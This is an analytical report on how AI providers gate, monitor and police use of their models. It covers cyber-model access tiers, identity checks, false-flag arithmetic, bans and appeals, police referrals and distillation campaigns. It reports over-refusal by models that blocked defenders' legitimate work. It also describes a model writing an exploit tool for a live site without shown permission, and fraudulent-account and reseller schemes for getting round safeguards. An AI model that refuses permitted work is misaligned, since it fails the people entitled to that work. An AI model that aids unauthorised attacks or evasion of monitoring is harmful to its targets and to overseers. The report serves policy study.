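On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI added tiers to its access programme and said it was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI first released the model to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a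 shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

The GPT-5.5 version followed in May with three levels: the ordinary model, the same model with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Under the ordinary safeguards, the user gets either a warning with an invitation to apply for access, or a refusal with a safer alternative, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the attack code, a vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions.

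The user then asks to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to help check systems the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a tool for attacking the site and tests it successfully on a local service. Nothing in the request shows that the user has permission to attack the website, so OpenAI is relying on the approval and on the customer's promise to stay within it.

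OpenAI said it intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing to help than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. On August 10, it introduced Blue and Red along with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had also trained to be better at some tasks, such as finding unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the new model did better than the general GPT-5.6 Sol on two of four capability tests and worse on the other two. The model also found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which an attacker could have combined to escape one of its protections.

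The difference in compliance was much larger. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. With Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removed safeguards around the model but not the refusals OpenAI had trained into it. The test does not show how much Blue helps with the everyday defensive work it is meant for, but it may explain why some researchers had complained about persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

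By late November, OpenAI had tied the tiers more closely to particular models. Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the customer had Red. A Blue user therefore had to choose between the newest model and a more permissive one. In August, OpenAI had said that approved individuals could get either tier. Individuals could now apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception.

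### Ordinary accounts and biology

OpenAI may ask for identity verification before it opens certain models or features, though most people who use a chat app or API never go through this. Applicants submit an original, physical identity document from a supported country, and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that staff cannot override a result or give details of the decision. An applicant who fails keeps their existing access.

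Anthropic also rejects photocopies and digital identity cards, but it is more lenient when verification fails. Users can try several times and then contact the company through a form, according to *Identity verification on Claude*.

Age checks can be much less intrusive. Anthropic lets adults prove their age with a selfie. An outside company estimates the user's age from the photo and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. Anthropic doesn't need an identity document because it only needs to know that the user is over 18. A cybersecurity scheme cannot work this way if it depends on knowing whom to hold responsible.

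OpenAI has two schemes for biology, and both put more of the burden on institutions. One gives vetted organisations access to its general models for biological research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The organisation must have a way to report misconduct, and it must name someone to watch for misuse by insiders. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse, and OpenAI can suspend it without a refund.

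The other scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for the life sciences. It began with qualified US companies such as Moderna and Amgen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. It now has a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for more advanced biology. The Research tier offers newer models and less strict monitoring. Labs at US universities can apply through a separate plan without API access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

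Daybreak Blue has a route for someone working alone, but neither biology scheme does. Excluding such people is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, because most serious biology research takes place in institutions that already supervise it, whereas a person with a laptop can find an important security flaw.

### Two kinds of error

A provider that vets applicants can mistakenly admit an attacker or refuse a defender, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers apply, and the provider's standard rule admits 80% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers.

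| Rule | Defenders admitted | Defenders refused | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (admits 90% and 15%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Standard (admits 80% and 5%) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Strict (admits 60% and 2%) | 6,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

Moving from the loose rule to the standard one keeps out ten more attackers and 1,000 more defenders, or 100 defenders for each attacker. Moving to the strict rule keeps out only three more attackers but 2,000 more defenders, or about 670 for each attacker. That could still be worthwhile if one attacker could use the model to shut down hospitals, but not if the attacker could get similar help from another model. The refused defenders can still use the public version, so they lose only the capabilities it lacks.

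The number of attackers also doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Asking for more paperwork may stop careless amateurs but not an intelligence service with a registered front company and certified staff. The two attackers who pass the strict rule could do more damage than the other 98 would have done.

Allowing retries also affects both errors. If everyone refused under the standard rule applied again with the same odds, the provider would admit 96% of defenders in total, but also almost 10% of attackers. Real attempts are not independent, since someone without an accepted passport will fail every time. Still, the risk of admitting more attackers helps explain why providers limit retries. In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals for Daybreak verification, though by late November some applicants could try again.

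Better evidence can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A reviewer who phones a client to confirm a contract can clear an honest tester or catch a forged document, but this takes time. A provider also needs to find out how often it is wrong. Misuse will expose some of the attackers it admits, but a defender it wrongly refuses may just go elsewhere. A provider that investigates only misuse will therefore see many more reasons to tighten its rules than to loosen them. Rechecking a random sample of refusals would help correct this.

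### Who gets turned away

Independent researchers have fewer ways to show that their work is genuine. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), one blocked researcher got Anthropic's approval within three hours, and early approvals seemed to favour people with public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or published discoveries. That preference is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the evidence Anthropic now requests from applicants for Red Team Access.

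Some applicants pass the document check and are still refused. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company described seeking access for personal research. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. At OpenAI, Persona accepted the documents, but OpenAI said the researcher's identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible, and support staff said they could not help. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* made a similar complaint about ordinary verification in August 2025.

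Approved users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026, OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after correcting an error in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply. One user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had had access for more than a month before becoming ineligible. The original approval may have been the mistake, but a user who gets no reasons cannot tell. These forum posts do not show how common such cases are, since people who pass verification have little reason to post.

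Other applicants are not eligible under the rules. Someone whose only valid identity card is digital cannot pass either company's identity check. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is only for US universities. In October, Anthropic said it considered an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Even an honest firm can do little to change the laws of its country. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

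In April, OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it preferred objective criteria and automated checks to manual decisions about access. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) interprets this as criticism of Project Glasswing, whose partners Anthropic picked. It adds that OpenAI's approach depends on its checks keeping attackers out.

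OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and some are subjective, such as an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A company with thousands of customers can show this more easily than one with ten. Large firms are also more likely to have single sign-on, certificates and compliance staff. The criticism that vetting favours them therefore has some merit, although a big contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

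The approval rules most affect firms that sell security services. OpenAI's standard Daybreak approval covers only a company's own internal security work. To use the models for clients, a security firm has to join a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM, PwC and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presents this as a way to reach more organisations, and a small hospital may well be better off hiring an expert than running the model itself. But the client does not get its own access, and a small security testing firm outside the programme has to compete without the models. Anthropic also requires separate approval for client work and aims to decide in about a week.

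The two companies have partly switched positions on access for individuals since April. Anthropic first offered its Mythos models only to organisations it chose, but it now includes the latest one in Defense Access, so an independent researcher can apply for it with a passport and a paid plan. OpenAI reserves its specialised cybersecurity models, and reduced refusals on its newest general models, for the tier that individuals can't apply for.

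## Monitoring use and responding to misuse

Providers don't vet most users, and an approved user's purpose can change, so providers rely on monitoring to find misuse. Software checks far more conversations than staff could read, and people review some of what it flags.

### From an automatic check to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence. Automated systems first scan what users write and do. OpenAI uses safeguard classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. People can also report content, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*.

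Some warning signs only appear over time. Asking when an office closes seems harmless unless the same person spent the previous week writing about hurting someone who works there. In October 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT would share risky information more cautiously when a user's recent chats contained signs of possible violence. It did not define those signs, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out.

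When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged part and the surrounding conversation, and checks the user's past behavior. A description of a shooting might come from a novelist, a frightened student or someone making plans, and software often can't distinguish between them. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or refer the case for a more detailed investigation.

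The mildest response is a refusal or a safer answer, which the model can give without waiting for a reviewer. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). People who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material may get a warning or a temporary suspension, and those who keep asking can lose their accounts permanently, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). A provider can also lower an account's rate limit to slow automated misuse while staff investigate.

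A ban is the most severe step a provider can take by itself. OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal a ban. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users log in to their account to reach the appeal form, and those with personal accounts can still export their data.

Providers should have better evidence for stronger responses to misuse. A suspicion that would not justify closing an account can be enough to refuse a request, because a user can rephrase a question that was mistakenly refused but may lose a tool they need for work if they are mistakenly banned.

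### What each route lets a provider see

A provider can see one person's conversations over weeks or months in its own chat app, but through an API it sees only what a customer's application sends. Suppose a pupil uses a homework app to ask how a nerve poison works. The provider may receive only the question. The app's builder may know that the pupil is taking a chemistry course, but it may have no safety staff.

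An application can also divide one job into hundreds of automated requests, none of which makes much sense alone. Ansari distinguishes between the developer that trains a model, the company that builds it into a service, the person who fine-tunes it and the end user. Any of them could be responsible for misuse, but an API provider often deals directly with only one.

A provider can also end a conversation or alert a parent in its own app, but in an application built on its API, it needs the builder's help to do so. Without safety identifiers, it may have to suspend the whole application to stop one person. This gives providers a reason to help builders do their own monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a detection tool and practical guidance for developers.

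A developer's checks may not apply when customers reach its model through a cloud company. Anthropic, for instance, says it runs hash matching for child abuse images on its own services.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it hard to detect without also flagging many innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of 100 million conversations with a model are harmful, and that a quick check catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that a closer check of everything flagged keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

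| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the quick check | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the closer check | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

The quick check wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations. But there are about 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so more than 99% of its flags are false.

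If each flag took five minutes to review, staff would spend about 8,400 hours on the conversations flagged by the quick check, or about 155 hours on those still flagged after the closer one. But the closer check misses 95 harmful conversations, on top of the 50 that the quick check missed. If the provider automatically banned everyone whose conversation was still flagged, it would ban more innocent people than guilty ones.

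Reducing false alarms can affect the workload more than catching more misuse. If the quick check caught 99% of harmful conversations instead of 95%, it would find 40 more. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless ones instead of 0.1%, it would raise 90,000 fewer false flags. A provider might still prefer to find the extra 40 if any of them could lead to deaths.

The closer check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the quick one. If both flag crime fiction as real plans, many of the false flags will remain.

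Looking at a whole account can also help distinguish misuse from false flags. A harmless user who has 100 conversations, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has about a 10% chance of at least one flag but less than a 0.5% chance of two or more, so repeated flags are much better evidence of misuse than a single flag. However, this calculation assumes that false flags are independent, and a crime novelist might trigger the same classifier every day.

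Hash matching largely avoids the problem because it looks for known files without judging what someone means. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same period, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The companies may differ in how many users they have and how many images those users upload, so the difference does not show that abuse is more common on OpenAI's services.

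### Bans, appeals and reversals

The number of accounts Anthropic bans has risen sharply. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. The campaign group No AI Lockout cites the company's figure of 1.45 million for the second half, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

Appeals have also succeeded more often. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of those appealed. In the next six months, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, nearly 11%. It may have banned more users by mistake or reviewed appeals more generously.

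The number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate from these figures. If users who did not appeal were innocent at the same rate that appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The real number is probably much lower, because a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent people also do not appeal, and a reviewer can wrongly reject an appeal. An independent review of a sample of bans would give a better estimate.

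The totals do not measure dangerous behaviour either. Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries and for other breaches of its terms. A provider may close large numbers of accounts used for distillation, and one person can hold many accounts. OpenAI gives no comparable total on its main transparency page, and it did not say in its October announcement about violence how many accounts it had banned or paused.

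### What companies report about misuse

Providers also publish reports on individual cases. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced bans on two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, used for covert influence campaigns.

The Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, where they appeared to run a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center. Its local employees wrote much of its published research themselves and seem not to have known who they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

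The operators used ChatGPT to make some of their fake material, but mostly to write reports for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, as saying that this shortcut "helped get them caught". OpenAI could read the operators' own descriptions of their work, which outsiders couldn't see from the centre's website.

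Those descriptions were not always true, since the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. But news coverage supported part of one claim, that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded to coverage in Poland.

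Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this campaign Category 5 on a six-point scale of reach, its highest rating for any operation it has disrupted. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operators' social media comments, which got little attention, Category 2. In both cases, getting into real publications seems to have mattered more than producing a lot of text.

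Google and Anthropic publish similar reports. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, from January 2025, found that government-backed hackers used the company's Gemini models to work faster but had not yet gained new capabilities. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The model carried out most of the operation, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

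These reports cover only the misuse that companies noticed. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is most of them or a small fraction. A rise in the number could reflect more misuse or just better detection. Some users also take steps to avoid detection, and the counts leave out those who succeed.

Each company also sees only part of what a user does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use in other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not how they were used.

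Providers cannot easily use random checks of conversations to measure how much misuse they miss. In the example above, the quick check missed 50 harmful conversations among the almost 100 million it did not flag. A random sample of 100,000 of these would contain, on average, 0.05 harmful conversations. Staff could read the whole sample, find nothing, and still not know whether the system had missed 50 or 500. Testers can instead submit their own harmful conversations and count how many the system catches, but this works only for kinds of misuse they have thought of.

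### How much to keep, and who can read it

Providers process everyone's conversations to find misuse, and their staff read some harmless ones. In the example, reviewers would read about 100,000 harmless conversations after the quick check but only 1,000 after the closer one. A good second check therefore saves time and protects privacy. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires confidentiality, but users who thought their conversations were private may still object to a stranger reading them. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology.

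Keeping conversations for longer helps investigators find misuse that develops slowly. If a provider deletes everything after 30 days, OpenAI's usual limit for API content, investigators will see only the last month of an attack prepared over three months. Providers can keep suspicious material for longer. Under its 2025 consumer policy, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. A mistaken flag can therefore affect a user's privacy long after a reviewer has dismissed it.

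Authorities can also ask for whatever data a provider keeps. OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the second half of 2025, and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. It received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. Between the same two periods, requests for other data, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620. Anthropic explains that a US agency can also ask a provider to preserve a user's data for 90 days, but that this does not itself require the provider to disclose it.

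Businesses with zero data retention avoid most of these risks, but the provider has no log to search for patterns of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore restricted or adapted the arrangement for some models. A hospital or bank can negotiate these terms, but an ordinary ChatGPT user has to accept them or stop using the service.

Providers can also study conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in a December 2024 paper, uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details, groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. This lets analysts see what people use Claude for without reading their chats. Clio leaves out groups with too few people, since these could identify someone.

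Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam. The accounts' prompts had a similar structure, although none looked harmful alone. Clio also helped the company find mistakes in its other checks, where classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs and people discussing combat in the game *Dungeons & Dragons*.

However, the same protections make this kind of analysis poorly suited to finding one dangerous person, because it covers only groups large enough to protect their members' privacy. A provider that wants to find a single user planning an attack still has to look at individual conversations and decide what to do about them.

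### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI detected conversations about gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned the account, but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old user killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before dying by suicide. Another 27 people were injured.

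OpenAI's rule at the time allowed a referral to the police if a human reviewer decided someone was an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher standard for contacting the police. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported.

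Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and 30 more followed in September. British Columbia then sued OpenAI and Altman on September 21 for failing to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The province wants compensation for costs such as a new school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

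The province claims that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved in the decision. Plaintiffs in the other lawsuits also argue that ChatGPT, especially GPT-4o, was a defective product that reinforced the user's violent thoughts.

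The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, notes that the plaintiffs still have to establish how specific the conversations were, who decided not to report them and whether a report could have prevented the attack. But OpenAI's own standard does not settle the legal question, because a court may decide that the law required more.

Providers have good reasons to set a higher standard for calling the police than for closing an account. They can ban somebody for what they have written, but a referral depends on a prediction of what that person will do. If a provider in the earlier example sent the police every conversation that remained after the closer check, more than half of the reports would be about harmless conversations. Officers would have less time for real threats, and some would visit frightened or mentally ill people who had done nothing wrong. People who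 have violent thoughts and want help might also stop talking about them.

On the other hand, a ban does nothing to stop the person's plans, and the provider can no longer see what they do on that account. If the provider tells nobody, it may have removed the only place where anyone could see the danger growing. The police may also know things the provider doesn't, such as whether there were earlier complaints about the person or whether they have access to guns, and can put a worrying conversation in context.

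OpenAI's published policy in April still required an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But OpenAI said its criteria were flexible, because a user might be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time in a conversation. This is a sensible change, since a rule that requires all three details will miss people who mention only some of them. OpenAI also said mental health and behavioural experts help it assess difficult cases.

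Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes a teenager's account over violence. In October, it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information they could misuse about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no violent intent. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that, for users of all ages, ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks or explain how the attackers got their weapons. Historians and journalists will lose some useful answers, because these limits apply whatever the reason for asking.

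OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals led the police to act or turned out to be groundless. Without those figures, it is unclear whether the company made too many referrals or too few. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with updates every six months.

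A legal duty to report could make decisions more consistent, but it might also discourage companies from looking for threats. 정 observes that a provider that monitors conversations may face more liability than one that never looks. It could face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a threat and a privacy claim if it does. In South Korea, for example, no statute requires private platforms to report plans for ordinary violent crimes, and a company that voluntarily discloses a user's conversations may have to show an urgent threat to life or safety.

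정 recommends that companies decide in advance who can make a referral and how to weigh the specificity of the threat, the target and the timing. They should also keep a tamper-proof record of each decision. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases are now asking OpenAI for its chat logs and its internal records of how it made the decision.

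## Limiting copying and resale when open-weight models exist

A provider can refuse, monitor or ban people only on its own service. If a banned user can get the same help elsewhere, the ban delays them a little, and the provider can no longer see what they do. Controls on use therefore work only while the capability is hard to get elsewhere, which is why Shevlane paired them with controls on modification and reproduction.

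People can get around a provider's controls in three main ways. A rival developer can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. A middleman can open accounts and resell access to people the provider has excluded. Those people can also wait for an open-weight model that is good enough for their purpose. These routes often overlap, because distillers buy access from resellers and some distillers publish the weights of the models they train.

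### How distillation works

A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models.

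Even a fairly small number of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

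Distillation doesn't copy the whole teacher model, and the student model's developer still needs a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

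| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence specific to that developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
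| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; the timing fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

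This evidence is specific, and Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution. However, most of it is in logs that only Anthropic holds, so outsiders cannot check it. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. DeepSeek's total was the smallest of the three, but it was still 30 times the number of answers in the Shanghai project.

OpenAI had made similar accusations 11 days earlier in a letter to a US House committee on China. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek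 released R1 in early 2025, the Taipei Times (2026) reported, and it told the committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Mahmood (2026) told the committee in April that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

The reported scale then grew. In June, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the totals cannot be added together.

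US security agencies backed the companies in September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and described distillation as the core of these developers' strategy. The agencies believed the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

Some details in this advisory are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, in August and September 2025. The models they say Moonshot distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These problems do not show that the main accusation is false.

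The agencies' most important claim for access policy is that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and on August 3 *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) discussed the policy debate over Kimi K3's release. If the agencies are right, output from one of the strongest hosted models helped train a downloadable one in less than eight weeks, even though Fable 5 launched with safeguards against distillation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

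### China's reply and what governments have done

China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

This reply is right about the technique but does not address the fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials came closer to addressing them in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

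American law may not treat distillation as theft. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thinks a trade secret claim is very unlikely to succeed under current law. Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would make the word meaningless. LawAI sees a more serious legal question in the use of false identities to get around access limits, which could support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

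According to a June report by the think tank CNAS (2026), an April 2026 memorandum from the White House science office described deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mostly based in China. By May, both houses of Congress were working on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a way to coordinate their defences, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation.

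In November, the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic argues that such limits also restrain distillation, since a developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects. Reuters points out that distillation could in turn make chip controls less effective by letting Chinese developers do more with the chips they have. Both can be true because distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't eliminate it.

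People still disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous. A count of exchanges cannot show how much distillation contributed. A better test would be to train the same student model with and without the teacher model's answers and compare the results.

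### What buyers get from an unofficial reseller

Resellers serve people a provider has excluded and people who cannot afford the official price or lack an accepted payment method. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Some developers also buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams, according to the US agencies. This can be much cheaper than paying by the token.

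Buyers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares official APIs with "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to give access to the same models. It identifies 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers and audits three of them, comparing how useful and safe the answers are and checking for "fingerprints", patterns in a model's output that help to identify it. The shadow APIs often behaved differently from the official ones, and at some of the addresses tested, the fingerprints suggested that the seller had lied about which model it was providing.

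Three services are too few to show how common this deception is among resellers. But a seller has an obvious motive to substitute a cheaper model, and most customers would struggle to notice. The deception also harms people who never used a reseller. If a researcher reports that GPT-5 fails at a task but was really testing another model, readers will draw the wrong conclusion about GPT-5.

The buyer takes on other risks too. The reseller can read everything that passes through its servers, and the provider can close the underlying account at any time. The buyer cannot easily complain to the provider, because using the service probably broke its rules.

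### What the defences cost honest users

Quotas on individual accounts are the simplest defence, but they work badly against somebody with thousands of accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, a number that a programmer who uses Claude all day could easily reach. A quota low enough to stop these campaigns would also block many paying customers.

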